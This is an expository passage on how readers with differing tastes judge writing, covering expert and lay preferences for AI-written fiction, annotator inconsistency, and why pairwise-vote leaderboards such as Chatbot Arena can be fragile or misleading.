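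The statistical model can't separate these cases because it estimates one average effect of length across all votes. Part of that estimate comes from contests between the same two models, which show whether each does better when its answer is longer. But a model may write more on the questions it answers best, so even this comparison mixes the effect of length with that of substance. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

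An experiment can come closer by changing style and holding content fixed, as Tripathi and colleagues tried to do. This works best for facts and format rules, which someone can check afterwards. Confidence is a fairly clear case, because a false statement is false in any tone. Even there, a doctor certain of a diagnosis should sound certain, and an answer that hedges only what is doubtful is more useful than one that hedges everything.

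It is hard to say what the experiment should hold fixed for fiction, because putting a story in plainer words changes the story, whereas a legal memo can give the same advice in plainer words. A leaderboard that adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary and emotional tone would remove much of what readers were voting on. A reader who wants to find out what happens to the tenth dentist will see the two ornate paragraphs in Story B as padding, but someone who reads for the prose may think they are the best part.

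## Why readers with different ideas of quality rank texts differently

Readers who disagree about ornate prose may notice the same things in a text but weigh them differently. Suppose all readers agree on how clear and how original three texts are, scoring each quality from 0 to 10. If some readers give clarity 80% of the weight and originality 20%, while others do the reverse, the two groups can still rank the texts differently.

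| | Clarity | Originality | Value to a clarity reader | Value to an originality reader | Equal-weight rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Text B | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Text C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Suppose one reader cares most about clarity and ranks three texts A, B, C, while another cares most about originality and ranks them C, B, A. A rubric that weights clarity and originality equally can put B first, though neither reader does. If 60% of readers share the first ranking and 40% share the second, A wins its pairwise comparisons with B and C by 60% to 40% and comes first. The two methods can therefore pick different winners even when no reader has misread a text, rushed or been swayed by something irrelevant.

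B wins under the rubric because it is a good compromise, but no reader in this group ranks it first. To do so, a reader would have to give clarity between 40% and about 57% of the weight. The pairwise votes alone can't show that the group is split, because a group of identical readers who each preferred A 60% of the time would produce the same totals. Thurstone's method assumed that there was no such split.

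The example also shows why agreement between judges is a poor way to choose between the methods. If both kinds of reader fill in the rubric honestly, they write down the same scores and agree perfectly. When they compare the texts, a clarity reader and an originality reader disagree about every pair. Two readers picked at random from the group would make the same choice only 52% of the time, barely more often than if they tossed coins, even though each of them is perfectly consistent. (Real readers probably wouldn't keep the criteria so separate. Someone who loves A for its clarity might also give it a 5 for originality, through the halo effect.)

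These three texts are an extreme case because the clearer texts are also less original. Every reader would rank a Text D last if it scored 2 for both clarity and originality. Differences in taste affect rankings most when each text is strong where another is weak, and least when some texts are bad in every respect.

Haswell and Elliot's annotated bibliography, *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (2019), reports that in the 1930s the psychologist Cyril Burt saw that a marker's general impression combines separate elements, which markers may value very differently. It also quotes Stephen Wiseman, an English chief examiner, who complained in 1949 that when he marked essays criterion by criterion, the obvious best essay often failed to come top. Wiseman's explanation was that an essay is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that the mark scheme weighted the criteria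 differently from how Wiseman would have.

### Five schools of thought among 53 readers

The classic evidence that readers differ systematically comes from *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), by Diederich, French and Carlton of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. They wanted to know why judges of college students' writing disagree, so they had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year students of widely varying ability. The readers came from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to get them to agree on a standard, because they wanted to see how educated people grade when left to themselves.

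The 53 readers disagreed a great deal. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. A few eccentric readers are enough to spread a paper's grades this widely, so the correlation between readers is a better measure of their disagreement. The median correlation was 0.31. If grades follow a bell curve, two readers with that correlation put about 60% of pairs of papers in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The history examiners in Ofqual's study, who had a mark scheme, had an average correlation of 0.53, which means they would agree on the order of about 68% of pairs.

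Diederich and colleagues looked for patterns in the disagreement by applying Thurstone's version of factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying tendencies behind many correlations, to the correlations between the readers' grades. If a dozen readers all grade the same papers higher than other readers do, the analysis links them to a common factor. The researchers found five factors, which they called "schools of thought", and the readers' comments on the papers helped to show what each school valued. One school cared most about ideas, one about form (how the paper was organised), one about mechanics (such as grammar and punctuation), one about wording, and one about what the researchers called flavour (roughly the style and personality of the writing).

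These schools were tendencies more than separate groups. Haswell and Elliot note that 16 of the 53 readers had a loading of 0.25 on the first factor, more than on any other. A loading measures how strongly a reader's grades are tied to a factor, and 0.25 is fairly weak. The schools explained most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of the variation in grades was either random or due to preferences peculiar to one reader.

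Readers who cared about ideas and readers who cared about mechanics still tended to favour the same papers. The five factors were correlated, and a single general factor could account for those correlations, which Haswell and Elliot consider the study's most important result. Such agreement is plausible when the writers are students of widely varying ability, since a struggling writer may have both thin ideas and poor punctuation, but it is less plausible when the texts come from two capable language models.

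Averaging the grades would have hidden the schools of readers almost completely. If any two readers' grades correlate at about 0.31, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average grades from two panels of 53 readers would correlate at about 0.96. A researcher who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the readers valued different things in the texts.

Diederich later turned the factors into a scoring scale for teachers, with eight weighted criteria summed into a total. The factors had described how readers disagree, but the scale set a single standard with fixed weights, like the rubric that put Text B first. In *Paul B. Diederich?*, Haswell (2014) acknowledges that many critics, including Haswell, had called the 1961 study reductive, but argues that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for settling their differences, not to reduce each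 paper to one number.

### Two profiles among readers of stories

*The Reader is the Metric* looks for similar groups among people who read fiction by humans and machines. It combines five existing collections, which total 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Like the example of the three texts, it starts by treating a text's value to a reader as the sum of the text's features, each multiplied by the weight the reader gives it. But it uses 17 features instead of two, and software measures all of them. They include average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how cheerful the text is, how much its mood changes, and how easily a language model can predict its words.

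The analysis has four steps:

1. Add up all the scores that a reader gave each story, and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1 for that reader.
2. Form pairs of stories, count the one with the higher total as the reader's preference, and drop any ties.
3. Train a separate statistical model for each reader to predict these preferences from the differences between the two stories' features.
4. Measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions, and group readers for whom similar features mattered.

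The readers fell into two groups, although the grouping used no information about their backgrounds. One group was mainly lay readers, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. The other was mainly critics and professional writers, for whom the range of themes, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices and mood of the story mattered more. The human stories they favoured were less cheerful than the machine-written ones and had neighbouring sentences that were less alike. A story's predictability mattered about equally to both groups. Creative writing students were divided between the two.

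It is less clear how well these profiles predict what a reader will prefer. The paper charts the accuracy of each reader's own model on pairs left out of its training but gives no overall figure, and it doesn't test whether a reader's group alone would be enough to predict their preferences. It does report that a model allowing features to interact predicted better than one closer to a weighted sum, so readers' judgements are probably more complicated than the example of the three texts suggests.

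In LitBench, a collection of Reddit story preferences, a simple model based on recognisable features, such as introspection and shifts in tone, predicted 61.2% of the preferences. The best models that Fein and colleagues trained on whole stories predicted 78%. They then had one of these models pick the best and worst of 64 newly generated stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed both to crowd workers, who preferred the story the model had picked as best only 56.4% of the time. The workers may have had different tastes from the Reddit readers, but the new stories were also machine-written, unlike those the model was trained on, and some of the workers' choices were probably careless.

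### Whether the profiles describe taste

The lay readers and the critics in *The Reader is the Metric* judged different collections, so each kind of reader is tied to particular texts. The table shows how often readers favoured the machine-written text in the four collections for which the paper discusses this:

| Readers | Human-written texts | Machine-written texts | Preferences for the machine |
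|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Short film synopses from public databases | One small model | 57.6% |
| 10 creative writing students | Five comic stories | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | Synopses by the fiction writer Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude | 2.2% |

As the readers in the table become more expert, the human writing also gets much stronger, from lightly edited database entries to stories in a leading literary magazine. The machine's worse results therefore can't be attributed to the readers' expertise alone. The choice of machines also affects the results. The creative writing students' 23.0% covers 12 models of very uneven quality, and GPT-4 alone outscored the human writers on most criteria.

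The same problem affects the weights the analysis assigns to each reader. GPT-4's synopses had an average sentiment score of 0.78, far more cheerful than Pron's 0.05. Suppose a critic consistently preferred Pron for his wit, which none of the 17 features measures. The analysis could easily treat that critic as someone who dislikes cheerful stories, because cheerfulness separates the two writers so well. *The Reader is the Metric* acknowledges that its data can't show which features caused the preferences, and that finding out would take experiments that change one feature at a time.

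Adding up rubric scores can also hide differences in what readers value. A reader who cares most about clarity and one who cares most about originality can give Texts A, B and C the same score on every criterion. Their totals would then match, and the analysis would treat them as having the same taste, because it can detect differences in the scores readers give but not in how they would weigh those scores.

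### Writers and general readers judge the same excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* is a better test because it gives both groups the same texts and the same pairwise comparison task, so a difference in method can't explain why the groups disagree.

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or former students on master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an account of what the excerpt should contain. With three writers for each of 50 authors, this produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. For 30 living authors, the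 researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works, which produced another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers then acted as expert readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the excerpts. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

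| | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: AI's share of choices | Experts: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: AI's share of choices | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

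An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpts, but these ratios look more dramatic than the votes behind them. When the AI excerpt wins 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human one are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. The odds ratio divides one by the other, which gives about 8. It is therefore the square of the ordinary odds, and a ratio of 8 doesn't mean that readers chose the AI excerpt eight times as often. (The paper gives the shares for fine-tuned AI. The shares for prompted AI follow from the odds ratios by the same calculation.)

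When the models had only a prompt, without fine-tuning, the experts chose the human excerpt as better written nearly three times out of four, while the general readers had a modest but clear preference for the AI excerpt (95% interval for the odds ratio, 1.53 to 2.15). The paper also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, the general readers by a wider margin.

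A preference for the kind of writing that they and their colleagues produce doesn't alone explain the experts' earlier choices. Members of the group had written all the human excerpts, so this preference may have influenced them somewhat, but they later chose the fine-tuned model's excerpts over their colleagues' work.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the same 28 expert writers with 131 general readers, and settles each pair of excerpts by majority vote. On quality, the experts preferred the human excerpt to prompted AI in 82.7% of verdicts, and the general readers did in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of verdicts, and the general readers did in 68.9%. This last difference between the groups was not significant, although the paper with 516 general readers did find a significant difference after fine-tuning.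 The smaller analysis had only 90 majority verdicts from each group, so it could easily have missed a gap of this size. The expert results in the two papers come from the same writers, so they don't confirm each other.

### What the agreement figures show

The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their kappa for quality rose to 0.67 after fine-tuning, which means that two experts picked the same excerpt about 84% of the time. Overall, they chose AI excerpts 58% of the time and human excerpts 42% of the time, so they were mostly agreeing about which excerpt in each pair was better, not just voting for one kind of author.

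Two general readers judging the quality of prompted AI writing agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers attribute this to diverse tastes, which is possible, since perfectly consistent readers in the three-text example agreed only 52% of the time. But random choices would also produce low agreement. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations, which makes careless work less likely but doesn't rule it out. To separate varied tastes from random choices, they would need the same readers to judge the same pairs twice. Random choices can't explain why general readers preferred the AI excerpts on quality, since they would only pull that preference towards 50%.

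### Do experts see more, or want something else?

The experts may have noticed flaws that the general readers missed, or the two groups may have noticed much the same things but valued different qualities in a text.

Results from an AI detector, Pangram, add little support to the idea that experts notice more. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so before fine-tuning its score was almost a label for who had written an excerpt. At that stage, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with high detection scores, while general readers were not, but this largely repeats the finding that experts preferred the human excerpts. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection and the experts' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

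Judging style comes closer to having a right answer than judging quality does, because readers have the original passage in front of them. When the AI was only prompted, general readers split almost evenly on style, as they would if they couldn't tell which imitation was closer. When fine-tuning improved the imitations, they chose the AI excerpt 80% of the time, so they could recognise a good likeness if it was close enough. The experts therefore probably did notice more about style than the general readers.

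The general readers didn't split evenly on quality. Missing the flaws in the AI excerpts would explain why they didn't share the experts' dislike, but they must also have liked something in those excerpts.

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, readers' written explanations suggest that general readers and experts valued different things. General readers mostly praised writing for flowing well, being organised and being easy to follow. Experts wrote more, 126 words on average against 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' motives and particular images. In one pair, an expert admired a narrator's internet slang because it revealed the character. A general reader found the narration too conversational and hard to follow, and preferred the simple language of the other excerpt. In another pair, a general reader called an excerpt very abstract and said that this suited its subject,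 so they understood at least part of what the expert admired, but they still preferred the excerpt that was easier to read. The non-experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study likewise favoured AI stories that they found wordy.

Other comments are harder to classify. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. This is a legitimate taste if the reader was judging quality, but a mistake if they were judging how closely the text matched Wallace's style. Written reasons are also imperfect evidence of why people chose a text, because they may choose first and find reasons afterwards. Creative writing students have practice in explaining their choices, so their longer answers don't prove that they noticed more when choosing.

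The experts' agreement is ambiguous for a similar reason. Two of them independently criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. They may both have detected a real flaw, or both have learned to object to explanation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl on how the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. Experts from each period might agree closely among themselves and still reject the other period's favourites. The 28 writers all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old, so their agreement may not extend to experts in general. Reading habits may also matter. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts and enthusiasts judged very short stories in Spanish, and their verdicts varied with both their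 training and their reading habits.

The 1961 essay study offers some evidence that training improves judgement. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. If lawyers, for example, had a distinct taste, they should have agreed most with other lawyers. The result makes more sense if the English teachers were judging the qualities that everyone valued, but with fewer errors. However, the essay writers varied widely in ability, so their work had more plain weaknesses for a trained reader to catch than a pair of polished literary excerpts would.

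Experts' priorities can also shift with the task. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which of their preferred excerpts a machine had written. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. This may be an excuse, since the writer had just learned of preferring a machine's work. If the account is accurate, the writer used much the same standard as the general readers rather than the one the writer would defend.

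The evidence suggests that experts notice more than general readers, especially about style, but that much of the disagreement about quality comes from differences in taste. Researchers could test this directly by showing general readers the experts' reasons and asking them to choose again. Readers who changed their minds would probably have missed something the first time, while those who understood the objection and kept their choice would have a different idea of good writing.

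## How differing readers are combined into one ranking of models

A leaderboard turns the votes of experts, general readers and everyone else into one score per model, so its result depends on how many of each kind vote. Suppose experts choose model X over model Y 20% of the time, and general readers choose X 60% of the time. If s is the share of votes that come from experts, then

X's win rate = 0.2 × s + 0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.6 − 0.4s.

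If readers' preferences stay the same but the experts' share of the votes rises from 10% to 40%, model X's share falls from 56% to 44%. Model Y takes the lead once experts cast more than a quarter of the votes.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. With 10,000 votes, each of those two results has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so two careful studies could find different clear winners. Average rubric scores also shift with the mix of readers.

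In practice, groups of readers can differ enough that the mix of readers decides the winner. When creative writing students and general readers compared literary excerpts, the general readers chose prompted AI over human writing 57% of the time, and the students, who were the expert group, did so 27% of the time. At those rates, human writing wins the pooled vote once experts cast more than about 23% of the votes. Each pair had three expert readers and about 20 general readers, so pooling the votes would have given the AI excerpts a win with about 53%, and the total would not have shown that the experts strongly disagreed.

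Researchers who know which group each vote came from can weight the groups to match the people who will use the model. A literary publisher and a company that makes a homework app would use different weights and could correctly reach different rankings from the same votes.

### A cycle that looks like a tie

Sometimes no single ranking fits the group at all. Suppose three readers rank three stories:

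| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | A | B | C |
| Reader 2 | B | C | A |
| Reader 3 | C | A | B |

Three readers can rank models A, B and C so that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each pair has a majority preference, but together these preferences form a cycle. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

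Each story gets two-thirds of the votes against one rival and one-third against the other, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Three readers tossing coins would, on average, produce the same equal scores. The difference appears only in the results for each pair (67% instead of 50%), which a leaderboard of scores alone doesn't include.

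Missing pairs can even lead the model to produce a confident ranking. Suppose no reader compares A with C. A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, so the model multiplies the odds and gives A an 80% chance of beating C, although two of the three readers prefer C to A. Leaving out a different pair would put a different story first.

### Telling random error from taste

When X beats Y by 60% to 40%, readers may have a stable disagreement, or they may all be slightly unsure. The table shows three groups of readers who would all produce that result:

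| Readers | Two different readers agree | One reader makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks X with a 60% chance each time | 52% | 52% |
| 60% always pick X and 40% always pick Y | 52% | 100% |
| Two-thirds pick X 80% of the time, one-third pick it 20% of the time | 52% | 68% |

Agreement between readers is the same in all three groups, so it can't separate error from taste, but asking the same readers to judge the same texts again can. The second round should come long enough after the first for readers to have forgotten their answers. It should also swap the order of the two texts, so that someone who always picks the one on the left doesn't appear consistent.

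If researchers suspect that particular groups differ, they can also compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. In the example of experts and general readers, two experts would make the same choice 68% of the time and two general readers 52%, but an expert and a general reader would agree only 44% of the time. Random error alone can't push agreement below 50%. Researchers can still find a false difference by trying dozens of groupings and reporting the most striking one, so they should test the grouping on new votes.

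When the groups aren't known in advance, researchers can infer them with a statistical model. They assume that there are several types of reader, give each type its own Bradley-Terry scores, and estimate the scores together with the share of readers in each type. This requires several votes per reader, because with one vote each, the three groups in the table would look identical. Adding types always improves the fit to the votes used for fitting, even if those votes are pure noise, so the extra types are justified only if they help predict votes that the researchers held back.

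Public leaderboards are poorly suited to any of this, because most visitors never judge the same pair twice.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found repeated judgements in two existing datasets. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings and choices.) In the first, PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello" three times, got the same friendly reply each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

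The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a judgement on the spot, based on whatever came to mind. For example, a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model got 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced in one case and evasive in the other. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting depends on their own sense of what people could plausibly care about. The search matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the rest of the conversation, so some matched replies may have deserved different scores.

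The 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the search kept only contradictions. The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea. In it, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers considered three pairs of requests equivalent, but 16.7% of the time, the same person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. At least one pair wasn't perfectly equivalent, though, because one request asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and the other left that condition out.

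The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results as well as adding noise. But the way inconsistency was measured could explain at least part of the effect. Someone who scores every request between 90 and 100 can never differ from themselves by 15 points, so they count as consistent even if they hardly read the requests. Removing "inconsistent" annotators may therefore partly mean removing those who use the middle of the scale. The study doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are more accurate or that training on them would produce a better model.

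A consistency check also misses people who misunderstand a question in the same way every time. If one annotator thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, both can pass the test and still disagree. The check also covered scores rather than choices, and a person whose scores all drop by 30 points on a bad day could still choose the same reply from every pair. The paper cites research from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number, so consistency under one method may not carry over to the other.

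### How few votes decide first place

Chatbot Arena averages over far more people than these datasets do, but its top places have sometimes depended on very few of them. As mentioned earlier, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found two votes out of 57,477 whose removal changed the leader. Trying every combination of votes would take impossibly long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and then recalculated the ranking exactly. They did the same for other rankings:

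| Ranking | Source of the results | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
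| MT-bench | Expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Both influential votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets, in which a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives upsets a lot of weight. If a model has a 10-in-11 chance of winning, one loss lowers its score about as much as ten wins raise it. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong answer, not paid attention, or not known which was better.

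But careless voting isn't needed to explain the result, because the basketball ranking was almost as fragile and game results don't depend on votes. The size of the gap between the top two probably matters most. The paper suggests that MT-bench was sturdier because it used experts and carefully written questions. But its ranking was also fairly sturdy with AI judges, which makes the questions or a wider gap between its six models a more likely explanation than the experts.

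When two models are almost level, it is fairer to call them tied than to treat the ranking as broken. Arena shows such ties by giving each model a range of possible ranks. These ranges don't fully solve the problem, because the researchers also found rankings in which one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the margins of error, but lost the lead when they removed a small share of the votes.

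Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk, and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes defences developed with the site's operators.

### Who votes, and on what

A ranking can be stable and still reflect an unusual mix of questions. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* reports that about 28% of the site's prompts were about software, 25% writing and language, and 17% science (a prompt can count in more than one category). An AI model tagged 5.5% of prompts as the kind an expert would ask.

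The leading model depended on that mix. When the operators gave eight large occupational categories equal weight, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth. On expert prompts alone, the same version of Claude came first and Gemini fourth. The top 30 models were also further apart on expert prompts, where 84 points separated first from last, compared with an average of 56 in random samples with the same number of votes. Using the same number of votes makes the comparison fairer, because small samples tend to exaggerate the differences between models. However, the tags describe the question, not the voter, so a student who pastes in a professor's problem counts as asking an expert question.

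Less is known about the voters. Arena describes them as unpaid people with a real interest in the answers, including experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire. They have less reason to rush than crowd workers, but they may still be unrepresentative. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, a Scale AI study by Gu, Jeong and colleagues, found that on the company's own voting platform, a user's profession affects both the questions they ask and the models they prefer.

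For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 participants from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and Britain. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to such participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. Each participant held the same conversation with two unnamed models, for at least three turns, and then chose between them. A statistical model gave each language model an overall score plus an adjustment for each group, and the researchers weighted the results to match census figures.

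Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. Many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores, so some reordering from noise is inevitable, but noise alone would probably have affected the political and ethnic groups about as much. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have been asking for different things rather than judging the same answers differently.

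Creative work doesn't seem to show the same pattern. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), people compared models' marketing ideas, and the ranking was much the same for every age group from 25 to 64. Large differences appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 comparisons, where they could easily be due to chance.

### Disagreement that may only be noise

Small samples are also a problem for the most dramatic claims about leaderboards. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average Spearman correlation was only 0.043, which the paper takes as evidence that a typical user can learn almost nothing from the overall ranking.

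Personal rankings can correlate weakly with the overall ranking even if everyone has the same taste, because each person votes on only some of the models, a few times each, which makes their ranking erratic. The correlations were also noticeably higher with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes, a difference that taste can't explain. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) also got different results when they applied four ranking methods to the same data. A better test would split each user's votes in half and make a ranking from each half. If a user's two rankings don't resemble each other, there is no reason to expect either to resemble the overall one.

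Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the votes that picked a winner cancelled out, because another voter had made the opposite choice between the same two models. This happens when the winner of a typical pair gets 64% of the votes and the loser 36%. That split need not reflect a deeply divided public, since identical readers who were each slightly unsure would produce it too.

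Their stronger evidence comes from fitting separate rankings for each language or language family. The models' scores then spread much further apart, as expected if speakers of one language mostly agree with one another. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. However, a model could quite plausibly write well in English and badly in Arabic, and then the voters needn't differ in taste, because they are judging different texts.

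The size of the effect is harder to establish. Some groups had as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, so their scores can spread widely by chance. Randomly chosen groups showed less spread. If they were of similar size, this suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the spread in the original groups.

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the winning model a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. Much of this improvement could come from the way coverage is defined, because a ranking with wide gaps between the models and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote, even if all the voters had tossed coins. To show that the five rankings describe real groups, the researchers would have to decide which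 ranking applies to a voter before seeing the vote. They could do this by language, but not by person, because the data don't identify the voters.

### How the operators responded

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns the developers more than the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't like, and that one company tested 27. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, through luck alone.

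Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the paper's gain of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between versions. New votes do shrink the part of a score that is due to luck, but only if Arena waits for them. When the versions really differ, picking the best one is a sensible way to develop a model, although a company that can test 27 versions has more to pick from than one that can test two.

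The operators promised to label retired models and to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is to mark any score based on votes cast before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The ranking code and part of the data are now public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

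Arena has also partly moved beyond a single ranking. Besides the occupational leaderboards, it announced a service in February 2026 that uses over five million votes to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. The service accounts for differences between prompts, but not for differences between people, who may want different answers to the same prompt.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) takes those differences between people into account when drawing up the list, using a condition from voting theory called local stability. Roughly, a top-ten list is stable if there is no model outside it that at least a tenth of users prefer to everything on it. Suppose all ten models write the easy, flowing prose that most readers like, but 15% of users prefer an eleventh model to every one of them. The list is then unstable, even if every other user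 prefers the ten. Using Arena data, Haghtalab and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry rankings can violate this condition in practice, and that their own method comes much closer to meeting it. However, their method requires more comparisons from each user as the guaranteed list gets longer, and casual visitors are unlikely to make that many.

### When noisy votes are good enough

A ranking can be right even when agreement between voters is low. Suppose every voter has a 52% chance of picking the better model. Two voters then agree about 50.1% of the time, for a kappa near zero. A majority of three voters picks the better model only 53% of the time, a majority of 100 about 66% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 almost certainly. A leaderboard can therefore rank models using votes that would be useless for deciding which of two particular stories is better.

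Random votes have little effect on a clear lead. If a tenth of voters choose at random and the rest prefer X 60% of the time, X still gets 59% of the votes. Random votes affect the ranking more when models' scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

All of this depends on the errors being independent and on voters having similar preferences. If most voters prefer longer answers, 10,000 of them will favour the longer answer more reliably than ten will. If groups have different preferences, more votes give a more precise estimate of the average, which may not match any group. In the first example, where experts cast a tenth of the votes, X's win rate settles at 56%, though it is 20% among experts and 60% among general readers.

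In the extreme case, half the readers always choose X for its jokes and the other half always choose Y for its plots. Every large sample will show a tie. A company that trusts the result might pick the cheaper model, and half its customers would get the model they always vote against.

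## Designs that combine comparison with criteria

That company could learn more by asking its readers which model is funnier and which writes better plots. If most readers named X for jokes and Y for plots, the company would know that the tie came from a difference in taste, and could offer each model to the customers who want it. These narrower questions keep the simple choice of pairwise comparison and add the criteria of a rubric. Researchers have also combined the methods by scoring texts against fixed examples, by asking people to give reasons after they choose, and by working out a rubric from choices people have already made.

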